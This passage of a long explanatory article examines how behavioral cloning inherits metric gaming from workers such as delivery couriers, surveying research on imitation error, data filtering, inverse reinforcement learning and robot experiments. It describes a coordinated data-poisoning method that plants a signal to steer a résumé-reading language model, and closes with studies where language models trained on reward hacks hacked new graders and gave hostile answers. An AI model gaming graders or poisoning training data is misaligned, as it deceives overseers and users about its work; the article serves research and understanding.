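where the sum runs over all the actions. This equals the entropy of the workers' policy, which measures how varied their actions are, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the workers' policy and the model's. Training can't change the entropy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. A model flexible enough to represent the workers' policy therefore minimizes the loss by copying it, in every situation the workers encountered.

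Suppose the workers favor actions that score well on a metric M. A common model is π_W(a|s) ∝ exp(βM(s,a)), where a larger β means that workers favor high-scoring actions more strongly. Let U(s,a) be the value of the action to the intended task. M affects which actions appear in the log, but neither M nor U appears in the training loss, so the loss would be the same if U were reversed.

If J(π) is the total task value that a policy earns on average, the clone's shortfall from the best policy splits into two parts:

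J(best) − J(clone) = [J(best) − J(workers)] + [J(workers) − J(clone)]

The inherited gap is the difference between the best policy and the workers, and the imitation error is the difference between the workers and the clone. Suppose pressing on arrival scores 1 on the task and pressing early scores 0. The best policy scores 1 and the workers average 0.45, so the inherited gap is 0.55. The estimate of q will typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 entries, half a point with 10,000, and a twentieth of a point with a million. The inherited gap stays at 0.55 because more data only makes the estimate of the couriers' habit more precise.

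Theorists sometimes call the demonstrator "the expert", which can make their guarantees sound stronger than they are. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that a clone's results approach the demonstrator's as the number of recorded trajectories grows, and they stress that the demonstrator can follow any policy, good or bad. Their guarantee covers only the imitation error, so it does not limit the gap the clone inherits from the demonstrator.

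### Compounding error

The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is part of the imitation error. A model learns from situations couriers encountered, but it has to act in situations its own actions lead to. If it takes a wrong turn, it may end up on a street where no courier in the log ever rode. With no examples from that street, it is more likely to make another mistake.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a limit on how much worse a cloned model can do than its demonstrator. Suppose the model disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of decisions, measured in situations the demonstrator encountered, and each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result that, over T decisions, the model's total loss is at most the demonstrator's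 plus T²ε. For 30 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 0.9. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the limit on the added loss would be Tε, or 0.03.

In this bound, the couriers' gaming counts toward the demonstrator's cost, not the T²ε term. A perfect copy of the couriers has an ε of zero, so it has no copying errors to compound, but it still games as often as they do.

The T² bound is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues showed that a clone can often do better. They looked at whether the model and the demonstrator differ anywhere in a whole trajectory, instead of counting disagreements one decision at a time. Their bound doesn't grow with the number of decisions, T, if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the model uses the same parameters at every step, and the total reward for a trajectory has a fixed range. If every decision can earn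 a reward, the bound grows in proportion to T. It also shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, or more slowly, as 1/√n, if the demonstrator's actions vary, according to the summary in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026). The slower rate applies to couriers who press early 55 percent of the time.

Robots can do much worse, because a robot arm can be slightly off at every step. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can double with each step for a model that sees only the current state, which multiplies them by about a million over 20 steps. For a model that commits to five actions at a time and copies the demonstrator well over all five, the factor falls to about 1,300.

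Another remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method, the model acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the engineer adds those answers to the training data. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find that asking the demonstrator can also help a model that is too simple to represent the demonstrator's policy. In both cases the goal is to match the demonstrator's results. If a platform used DAgger with couriers who report early, the couriers would presumably recommend early reports in the new situations too. The model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also learn to game the metric in situations the log didn't cover.

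### Random mistakes and consistent habits

A model that gives early pressing a probability of 0.55 will press early 55 percent of the time if it samples its actions. If it always takes the most likely action, it will press early every time, and so game the metric far more than the couriers did. Had the couriers pressed early 45 percent of the time, the same rule would have produced a model that never presses early and so behaves better than every courier who does. Under this rule, a small change in the log near 50 percent can switch the model between always pressing early and never doing so.

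When there are more than two possible actions, the most common one may be something only a minority of workers do. Suppose 40 percent of couriers press early, 30 percent press on arrival, and 30 percent forget and press on the way out. A model that takes the likeliest action will always press early, although most couriers don't.

Random mistakes are much easier to remove, because they rarely match one another. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a model in which a corrupted action replaces the demonstrator's intended action in the record with probability η. The goal is to match the demonstrator's intended behavior, but ordinary cloning copies the corruption too.

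If the engineer doesn't know how the corruption works, it may be impossible to tell from the data which policy is clean. But Sriraman and colleagues give an interactive method that finds the clean policy when α(1 + ρ) is less than 1 and the clean demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Here α is an upper limit on η, and ρ is the largest probability that the corruption gives to any one action. This inequality ensures that the clean action is more common than any single wrong one.

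Suppose 55 percent of entries are corrupted. If the mistakes are spread evenly over 20 actions, ρ is 0.05 and α(1 + ρ) is about 0.58, so the method works. If every corrupted entry is an early press, ρ is 1 and the product is 1.1, so the guarantee fails. If early presses made up only 45 percent of entries, the product would be 0.9 and the guarantee would hold. Typing errors can therefore do less harm than gaming even when they are more frequent.

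Knowing exactly how the couriers game would help more with single decisions than with long sequences. For a single decision, an engineer who knew how much gaming to expect could subtract it from the logged frequencies. For a long sequence, examples of what an honest courier does next after a completely honest start are hard to find. If couriers gamed 55 percent of their decisions independently, only about one delivery in 3,000 would contain ten honest decisions in a row. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed can grow as (1 − η) to the power −(T + 2), where η is the corruption rate and T is the number of decisions. For ten decisions, that is a factor of about 15 at a corruption rate of 20 percent, and about 14,500 at 55 percent. This growth is the worst case for a learner with only a log, and Sriraman and colleagues' interactive method avoids it.

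### Training on the top performers

An engineer might keep only the entries from couriers who score well, to avoid copying the worst ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 couriers game the on-time rate. Because gaming raises the score, 60 percent of these 300 pass the cutoff for top performers, compared with 15 percent of the other 700. The table also includes a different filter, a check against restaurant beacons, which 10 percent of the gamers and 90 percent of the others pass.

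| Couriers in the training data | Gamers | Others | Gamers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Those who pass the on-time cutoff | 180 | 105 | 63% |
| Those who pass the beacon check | 30 | 630 | 5% |

Gamers are four times as likely as the others to pass the on-time cutoff, so the cutoff raises the ratio of gamers to others from 3:7 to 12:7. A second, independent cutoff with the same pass rates would raise it to 48:7, making gamers 87 percent of the total.

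The effect on the model can be even larger. Say the gamers always press early in some situation, the others never do, and everyone contributes the same number of entries. A clone that takes the most likely action would never press early there if trained on everyone, but always would if trained on the top performers.

The cutoff probably selects for skill too. The 105 others who pass may be the fastest riders in the city, and some of the gamers may also know the streets well. The resulting model could plan better routes than the average courier and also report more false arrivals, and both would make its on-time rate look excellent.

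Weighting examples works the same way as dropping them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper about training language models, describes training only on examples with a positive reward, each weighted by that reward. This is equivalent to cloning an imaginary demonstrator who produces each of these examples in proportion to its original frequency times its reward. If the reward is the platform metric, the imaginary demonstrator favors high-scoring examples more than the real workers did.

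### After the penalty is gone

If Eleme stopped fining couriers for late orders, reporting early would no longer save them money, and they might stop doing it once they noticed. A clone earns nothing and pays no fines, so the change would give it no reason to stop. Training fixed its probability of reporting early in each situation, and that probability stays the same until someone retrains it.

The workers' policy depends on the pay rule m as well as the situation s, so it should be written π_W(a|s,m). If the whole log dates from before the change in pay rule, the model learns π_W(a|s,old) and applies it under the new rule. Adding a column for the pay rule wouldn't help, because it would have the same value in every row.

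Retraining on a mixed log may not help much at first either. Suppose couriers press early 55 percent of the time under the old pay rule and 20 percent under the new one, and nine-tenths of the entries are from the old rule. If the log has no column for the pay rule, the clone learns a rate of 51.5 percent, and if it takes the likeliest action, it still always presses early. Adding the column lets the clone learn the two rates separately and use the current one.

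A cloned habit may not benefit anyone once the pay rule that encouraged it has changed. A clone of drivers who learned to refuse short trips under Uber's multiplicative surge would keep refusing them under additive surge, and could lose money by doing so.

### When the log leaves out the reason

A model can create false records even if every worker in the log was honest. Suppose the Indian parcel company's agents entered "Consignee unavailable" only after ringing the bell and getting no answer. The log would hold the address, the time and the remark, but not whether anyone answered the bell. If nobody is home for one parcel in ten, a clone that samples its actions will enter the remark for one parcel in ten, with no information about who is home. Nine out of ten of those remarks will be false.

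In symbols, let c be the context that the worker saw and the log omits. The clone learns the average

π(a|s) = Σ P(c|s) π_W(a|s,c)

where the sum runs over all the possible contexts. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes an equivalent way of producing the same behavior, which is to guess the missing context and then act as confidently as if the guess were an observation. The essay also notes that the failure is silent. People who know a lot ask few questions, so a model that copies them asks few questions too, including when it needs to.

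Averaging also spreads gaming across the clone's behavior. Drivers who refuse short trips may be gaming the platform by holding out for a better trip, or they may be heading home. If the log doesn't record when each driver planned to stop, the clone refuses short trips at the average rate all day, and nobody can tell which of its refusals came from gaming.

Engineers often give a model the recent history of a shift, hoping that it will reveal the missing context, but this can backfire. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues) uses a simple game with several levers, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner isn't told, and gets noisy feedback after each pull.

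Suppose one of five levers is correct, an expert pulls a wrong one 20 percent of the time, and feedback is wrong 30 percent of the time. The clone pulls a lever at random, and the feedback marks it as wrong. A sensible learner would now give that lever about a 10 percent chance of being correct. But every past pull in the clone's training data came from the expert, so the clone treats its own pull as the expert's. An expert is 16 times as likely to pull a given lever when it is correct as when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, this outweighs the bad feedback and puts the chance at 63 percent. The clone will probably pull the same lever again, and it will treat each repetition as further evidence that the expert prefers that lever.

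Swamy and colleagues call this latching. With these error rates, the clone in their experiment was still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls, while a learner that didn't count its own pulls as evidence matched the expert. The outcome depended heavily on the error rates, and in some settings the clone did fine.

A courier's history could have the same effect. Suppose couriers report early all through lunch at a restaurant where they know the kitchen is slow. A model that takes the last few reports as input will learn that early reports tend to follow early reports. Once the model is deployed, those inputs are its own reports, so one early report, perhaps sampled by chance, makes the next more likely, even if the kitchen is fast that day.

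In causal confusion, a related problem, the log contains the worker's reason, but the model relies on something else that usually accompanies it. Pomerleau's network, for example, steered by the ditch instead of the road. If slow kitchens are mostly busy at noon, a model might learn to report early at noon instead of at slow kitchens, even if its inputs include each kitchen's waiting times. Both rules would fit the log almost equally well, but moving the model to a city where people eat later would show which one it had learned.

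### Inferring the workers' reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind the actions instead of copying them, so it might seem to avoid these problems. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists the usual reasons to prefer it. A reward is often simpler than a policy, it carries over better to new environments, and a system that pursues it can outperform the people it learned from.

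That last advantage becomes a drawback when workers game the metric. A standard assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, couriers who press early 55 percent of the time must value an early press more than an honest one by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. This may be true of the couriers, because an early press protects their pay. The method has worked as intended and recovered a reward close to M. A system that maximizes this reward will press early every time, and might find ways to protect the courier's pay that no courier had thought of.

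Couriers may also care about the customer, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone isn't enough to separate that motive from the desire to avoid the penalty. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. For any behavior and any reward, there is a planner that would produce that behavior from that reward. The log therefore fits couriers who want to avoid the penalty and are good at it, but it fits equally well if they want to report accurately and are bad at it, or if they don't want anything and press buttons by reflex.

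More data can't settle the matter, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the person's policy. A preference for simple explanations doesn't settle it either, because the reflex explanation needs no reward and is therefore among the simplest. Any reasonable account of someone's goals also has an equally simple alternative, in which the person has the opposite goals and is consistently terrible at achieving them.

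People rely on assumptions when they make such inferences about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an algorithm needs assumptions too, and can't get them from observation alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes how far real behavior can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

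An engineer who assumes, plausibly, that couriers respond sensibly to money can compare their behavior under two pay rules. In the earlier example, early presses fell from 55 to 20 percent when the penalty ended. If couriers are noisily rational, the penalty added about 1.6 to the value of an early press, and without it they prefer an honest press by about 1.4. Subtracting the penalty's effect leaves a reward that favors honest reports.

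The remainder still reflects the couriers' own preferences, though, including getting home early and avoiding steep hills. These preferences may be reasonable, but they aren't the customer's, and no experiment with pay rules will make them so.

### When gaming does not transfer

A model can't copy an action it is unable to take, which is why Eleme's forecasting models don't report early. Similarly, a model that only accepts or declines requests can't log off to start a surge. But leaving an action out can still affect what the model learns. Suppose moderators keep 50 percent of a certain kind of post, remove 20 percent and skip the rest to save time. If an engineer drops the skipped posts, the trained classifier will remove about 29 percent (20 of the remaining 70), although the moderators might have judged the skipped posts differently.

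Gaming may also be too rare to affect what the clone does. A clone that always takes the most likely action won't reproduce a habit that appears in 5 percent of entries, as long as some other action is more common in each situation. If it instead samples its actions, it will reproduce the habit at the same rate, which is 50,000 gamed decisions a day if it makes a million. Filtering the demonstrations by the metric can also make a rare habit common.

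A habit can be rare in a dataset as a whole but common in one situation. For example, a log might cover 10,000 couriers, 50 of whom deliver to a tower with slow elevators. If 40 of those 50 press "delivered" in the lobby, they are 0.4 percent of all couriers but 80 percent of those at the tower. A model that takes the building as an input will probably learn to press "delivered" in the lobby of that tower and nowhere else. The habit would hardly show in average accuracy over the whole city.

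The same ability to tell situations apart can keep gaming out of the model's behavior. If the log marks which couriers faced the penalty, the model can learn their behavior separately from everyone else's, and the engineer can run it with the marker set to "no penalty". Worker identities could serve the same purpose if audits had shown which workers were reliable. Either way, the log has to include the marker, and the model has to rely on it rather than on something correlated with it.

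### What a small coordinated group can do

The tower couriers affect the model without meaning to, but workers who plan together could deliberately choose a rare situation in which to influence it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group needs to be.

In their model, a group controls a fraction α of the training data. Its members add a signal to their own entries, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and give all those entries the same target label. They succeed if the trained classifier gives the target label to other entries once someone adds the signal to them. If the company trains the best possible classifier on the combined data, the success rate is at least

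1 − ((1 − α)/α) × P₀ × Δ

P₀ is the share of ordinary entries that contain the signal. Δ measures how strongly those entries favor some other label, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the classifier is not the best possible, the formula has extra terms, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in a 2024 revision.

A group needs a majority only among the entries that contain its signal. Suppose it controls 1,000 entries out of a million, and the signal occurs in one in 10,000 of the rest, or about 100 entries. Even if all 100 have a different label, the group's entries outnumber them ten to one, and the formula guarantees success at least 90 percent of the time.

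Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that predicted each person's skills. The group inserted a small dash after every 20 words and changed the listed skill to its target. It reliably controlled the model's predictions by changing fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5 percent of the training data. When the group could change only the text of résumés that already listed the target skill, it needed about 10 percent of those résumés, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the target skill in its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

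Couriers who game on their own don't meet the conditions for this result. They control the label, which in a cloning dataset is the worker's own action. But they don't agree on a signal, and they mostly game in common situations that also appear in honest couriers' data. If every entry contains the "signal" and all the honest couriers act differently, P₀ and Δ are both 1, and the formula gives no guarantee unless the gaming couriers supply more than half of the data. If half a percent of couriers pressed early at ordinary restaurants, a sampling clone's rate of early presses would rise by at most half a percentage point.

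Real groups would also struggle to coordinate. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), Karan, Vincent and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members who misunderstood the instructions and used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some cases these mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100 percent to below 60. A group making up 0.25 percent of the data, with 10 percent of its members confused, did better than one twice as large with 40 percent confused. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) also notes that quantities like P₀ and Δ aren't available to a group in practice. The group would have to estimate them from its members' own data.

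The company can also make it harder for a small group to influence the model by using differentially private training, which limits how much any single entry can change the model and adds random noise to each update. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowding Out the Noise* that a group then has to be larger to succeed. But the method doesn't distinguish between reasons for being in a minority, so it would probably also weaken the influence of the few moderators who understand a regional dialect and label its insults correctly.

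## Experiments on imitating flawed demonstrators in control tasks

A platform often can't tell which logged actions helped the customer. In a simulated robot task, such as putting a can in a bin, researchers can check whether each attempt succeeded, so they can measure how a demonstrator's faults affect the cloned policy. But most of the demonstrators in these experiments are clumsy or noisy. A courier who games a metric may be highly skilled but pursue the wrong objective, so a method that works with clumsy demonstrators may still fail with workers who game metrics.

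### Better and worse robot operators

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people control simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The resulting collection, robomimic, became a common test for later methods. In its Can task, the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision.

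The table shows the clones' success rates in percent. Some clones saw only the current state, while others also had a memory of recent steps.

| Training demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 experienced | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 adequate | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 inexperienced | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
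| 100 experienced and 100 inexperienced | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

On Square, adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators' made the clone without memory worse but improved the clone with memory. The inexperienced operators were slow, but they were trying to put the nut on the rod, so their demonstrations probably included useful examples. The clone with memory did even better, reaching 84.0 percent, when it learned from 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator.

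A smaller test in the same study comes closer to gaming. One operator did the Can task twice from each of 100 starting positions, once putting the can in the bin and once throwing it outside. The clone without memory succeeded 64.0 percent of the time and the clone with memory 70.0 percent. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each model about 40 times during training, with 50 trials per test, and reported the best result. A clone that succeeded half the time would reach about 65 percent in the best of 40 such tests by chance, so the clone without memory may have copied both goals about equally often.

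Picking the best version of a model also requires a way to measure real success. Picking the version that best predicted held-out demonstrations, or just using the last one, led to 10 to 100 percent lower success than picking by measured success. A platform that picked the version with the best on-time rate might end up with the one that games that metric the most.

### Clones that follow the wrong cue

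de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. Its predictions match the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road the light stays off because the clone hasn't braked.

They tested this by showing clones the demonstrator's previous action. They printed it on the screen as a small number in three Atari games and added it to the model's inputs in two simpler control tasks. These clones either needed many more demonstrations to match clones that hadn't seen the previous action or never matched them. In Pong, these clones predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when they played.

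de Haan and colleagues also cite another team's experiment with simulated driving. A clone that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on the study's measure).

The same thing could happen with a work log. Suppose a delivery app starts a timer when the courier presses "arrived", but the log saves the screen a second after the press. A clone could learn to press "arrived" only when the timer is already running. It would then never press the button, because the timer doesn't start until it does. The clone would still score very well on held-out log entries, so an engineer who tested it only on those would miss the fault.

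To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then tried different subsets in each task and kept the one that earned the most reward. This took only tens of attempts in the two simpler tasks. They also asked the demonstrator what to do in selected situations, which helped in the simpler tasks but not in the Atari games.

This method could make a clone trained on a gamed log worse, because it is designed to find the true cause of the demonstrator's action. If couriers press early because a deadline is near, the deadline is the true cause, and a corrected clone will press early more reliably. Using the platform metric as the reward would also favor whichever inputs help the clone raise its score.

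Other fixes are narrower. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets clones that repeat the previous action, and requires no trials in the environment. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked, which a delivery log doesn't contain. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless the demonstrator is available to answer questions, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

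### Clones that see less than the driver saw

A clone can also fail because it can't see what the demonstrator saw, like a clone of the parcel agents that doesn't know whether anyone answered the door. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) shows this first in a maze. The demonstrator sees the goal and goes straight to it. The clone sees only a small area around itself, so it needs to explore, but none of the demonstrations show exploring. The clone did worse than a model with the same limited view trained by reinforcement learning. Cloning worked when the demonstrator had the limited view too.

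Grislain and colleagues then cloned human drivers in a simulator built on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, and tested the clones on 44,097 scenarios. With the full recorded scene, the clones hit another vehicle in 22.2 percent of scenarios and left the road in 7.8 percent. When they could see only 4 meters around themselves, the figures were 24.3 and 7.2 percent. The narrow view made surprisingly little difference, so the maze experiment is better evidence that missing information causes failure. Grislain and colleagues point out that even the full recording lacks things the drivers perceived, such as honking. That could explain some of the collisions, but ordinary imitation error could also explain them.

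The researchers also trained clones with a penalty for every moment they overlapped another vehicle or were off the road. With the 4-meter view, the share of scenarios in which the clone left the road fell to 4.3 percent, while the collision rate hardly changed. With the full scene, both rates fell by about one percentage point. Clones trained this way sometimes braked hard when something came into view, whereas the human drivers had usually seen it earlier and slowed smoothly.

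The penalty works because the simulator detects collisions itself, so the car can't avoid it by misreporting a collision. If a delivery model instead lost points for late orders, and the platform used the model's own "arrived" presses to decide who was to blame, the model could learn to press early even if no courier had ever done so.

### Copying an annotator's workflow

Most models trained on labelers' work learn only from the final answers. Chandok and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, trained models on the whole process, including how an annotator moves through an image, checks it and corrects mistakes. They built nine artificial tasks, such as tracking dots through layers of an image and marking points on animals' limbs. The annotator was a program that was given the correct answers and produced realistic sequences of clicks, including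 some deliberate mistakes followed by "undo". On the dot task, the program's behavior was within the range observed in four human annotators. The models predicted the location of the next click from screenshots.

In the dot task, the program misplaced and then undid 9.2 percent of its markers, while the clone misplaced only 1.0 percent. When Chandok and Park placed the clone just after a mistake, it clicked "undo" almost every time, so it had learned to correct mistakes. They attribute its low error rate to models' tendency to underrepresent rare actions. The low rate also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which scattered mistakes drop out because they rarely match one another.

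The clone did copy the program's consistent habit of switching to a different view of the image at the start of each session, although nothing on the screen prompted the switch. The clone picked this up late in training, after learning and unlearning it several times. If real annotators clicked through every layer of an image because their employer counted clicks, a clone would probably do the same. But a record of clicks could also help expose gaming, because it would show when a moderator chose "keep" without opening the post, which a table of answers would not.

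Chandok and Park also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether its next click would be a mistake. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 across all nine tasks. When trained on eight tasks at a time and tested on the ninth, it averaged 0.71. It scored 0.29, well below chance, on a task that involved naming an object, because the mistakes there were wrong categories instead of misplaced markers. A detector trained on slips of the hand may therefore miss wrong judgments, the kind of error a moderator under an accuracy target might make on purpose.

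They warn that clones inherit their annotators' biases and recommend using several annotators and auditing against ground truth. But if all the annotators share a bias because they work under the same metric, using several of them won't remove it.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to outdo the demonstrators with a method called T-REX. It starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best and learns a reward that gives better ones a higher total. If two demonstrations have totals R₁ and R₂, the probability that the second is better is

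exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the rankings as probable as possible. A second model then uses reinforcement learning to maximize this reward, and it may outperform the best demonstration.

Brown and colleagues recorded partly trained AI players in eight Atari games and ranked 12 demonstrations per game by their real scores. Their method, T-REX, beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, although T-REX still did slightly better than the best demonstration.

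In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked with up to about 15 percent of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Rankings by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were right for only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrators in five of eight games.

Gaming, unlike random noise, pushes ranking errors in one direction. Take two deliveries that are identical except that one courier pressed "arrived" early. If the honest courier ranks higher 85 percent of the time, with the other 15 percent being random errors, the best-fitting reward is higher for the honest press by log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. If the platform ranks deliveries by how little delay it blames on the courier, the early press can rank higher every time, and its learned reward keeps growing as training continues. This could happen even if only 1 percent of pairs differed in this way, so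 a low overall error rate doesn't rule it out. T-REX would then train a policy to game the metric more than the best gamer does.

More comparisons may not help either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three robot tasks in which learned rewards relied on misleading cues even with many comparisons.

T-REX also worked fairly well when Brown and colleagues ranked a learner's attempts by date, on the assumption that later ones were better. A platform could rank couriers' deliveries by date to avoid using its metric, but workers also learn to game it as they gain experience. Zhu Dahe, the Beijing rider, got used to riding against traffic as his late rate fell, so ranking his deliveries by date would have favored dangerous riding.

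*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, which doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator, adds different amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier versions are worse. Gaming can still mislead D-REX, even though the method doesn't use a score that gaming could corrupt. If the demonstrator skillfully presses early, noise makes the early presses less regular. D-REX would rank the noisy versions lower and learn a reward for pressing early.

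### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Platforms usually know which worker took each action. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this information to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is, without needing any scores. They assume that demonstrator i follows the best policy part of the time and otherwise acts at random:

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i)/|A|

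Here π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ_i is the demonstrator's skill, from 0 to 1. The method estimates the skills and the best policy together.

Beliaev and colleagues tested their method on a grid game with obstacles, where nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. It earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary cloning. Given chess endgames by players in five rating groups, it ranked the groups correctly without seeing the ratings, though the top two almost tied. On seven mixtures of the Square demonstrations from robomimic, it raised average success from 61.6 to 66.4 percent.

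The method could find the one competent player because the other nine didn't agree, but workers who game a metric often do. Suppose six of ten couriers always press early, four always press on arrival, and these are the only possible actions. The method will estimate that pressing early is the best policy, that the six are experts and that the four press at random. This fits the log better than the reverse because it attributes four couriers' actions to chance instead of six. The four honest couriers are consistent, but the formula can't describe someone who consistently does something other than the best action.

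If only four of the ten gamed, the method would choose the honest policy and rate the gamers as unskilled, no matter how high their scores were. It relies on agreement between workers, so it can work despite a gamed metric as long as honest workers are the majority and act alike. Relying on agreement wouldn't have been enough in Shanghai, where more than half of arrival reports were early.

Beliaev and colleagues leave flaws other than random noise to future work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) goes further by simulating demonstrators who differ in accuracy as well as expertise, and learning an extra component for each one. This approach might help with a driver who has a private aim, such as finishing the shift near home. It would probably help less with a fine that every courier faces, because comparing couriers can't reveal a bias they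 all share.

### Filtering by data quality

An engineer could instead discard poor demonstrations before training. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh) defines good data as data that keeps a clone in the situations its demonstrator encountered. By this definition, demonstrations of gaming are good data if a clone can copy them exactly.

In their theory, demonstrators who act consistently in similar situations are better to imitate, but their measure of consistency was a poor guide to success on robomimic. In Square, it was almost the same for experienced and inexperienced operators, although clones of the experienced operators succeeded 36 percent of the time and clones of the inexperienced ones 2 percent. (These clones differ from those in the earlier table.) Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the measure missed differences in strategy that appear only over several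 steps. Demonstration length was a better guide. Experienced operators took 190 steps on average and inexperienced ones took 350, and in both Can and Square, groups with shorter demonstrations produced better clones. The researchers compared these measures with success but didn't test them as filters.

On a delivery log, both measures could favor gaming. A courier who always presses early is more consistent than an honest one who forgets to press "arrived" one time in ten. A courier who presses "delivered" in the lobby logs a shorter delivery than one who waits for the elevator. Filtering for short deliveries would be close to filtering for a high on-time rate, which can raise the gamers' share of the data.

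Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, weight each demonstration by two scores. One is based on the reward it earned, which would be misleading if the reward came from a gamed metric. The other measures whether the robot could physically make the same movements, since the demonstrations may come from a robot with different joints. A similar check on a work log could reject a courier who appears to travel three kilometers in a minute, regardless of the courier's score. It wouldn't catch a courier who takes a slower route to look normal on the customer's map, because that trip is physically possible.

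Any filter that relies on an average can also miss a serious fault in one place. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that was learning to lift a leg through reinforcement learning. The exercise got harder whenever the robot's average joint error was below about 14 degrees. The average stayed near 4 degrees, so the robot passed every check, but the hip that should have lifted the leg was off by 59 degrees. A filter based on couriers' average accuracy could pass a rider who enters false times at only one tower. Bora recommends checking the largest error instead of the average, and counting how often a check fails anything, because a check that never fails anything provides no information.

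## Experiments on language models trained on examples of gaming

Most of the robot demonstrators were clumsy or noisy. Researchers have also trained language models on examples from skilled demonstrators that aim for a high score, which is closer to how couriers or moderators behave under a metric. These experiments study reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training or test measure without doing the intended task. For example, if a programming problem asks for the smallest of three numbers but checks the program on only one example, a program that just returns the expected number for that example passes the check but does not solve the problem for other inputs.

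### Harmless hacks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues built a set of training examples on harmless tasks for *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). Most of the examples satisfy a grader without doing the task properly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained to imitate the examples went on to hack in new environments and sometimes misbehaved in other ways.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the training on the same data with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. They asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training tasks, 100 times each, and another model judged the answers. All three models gave some hostile or harmful answers, and GPT-4.1 gave the most. Models trained on very similar examples without the hacks gave none.

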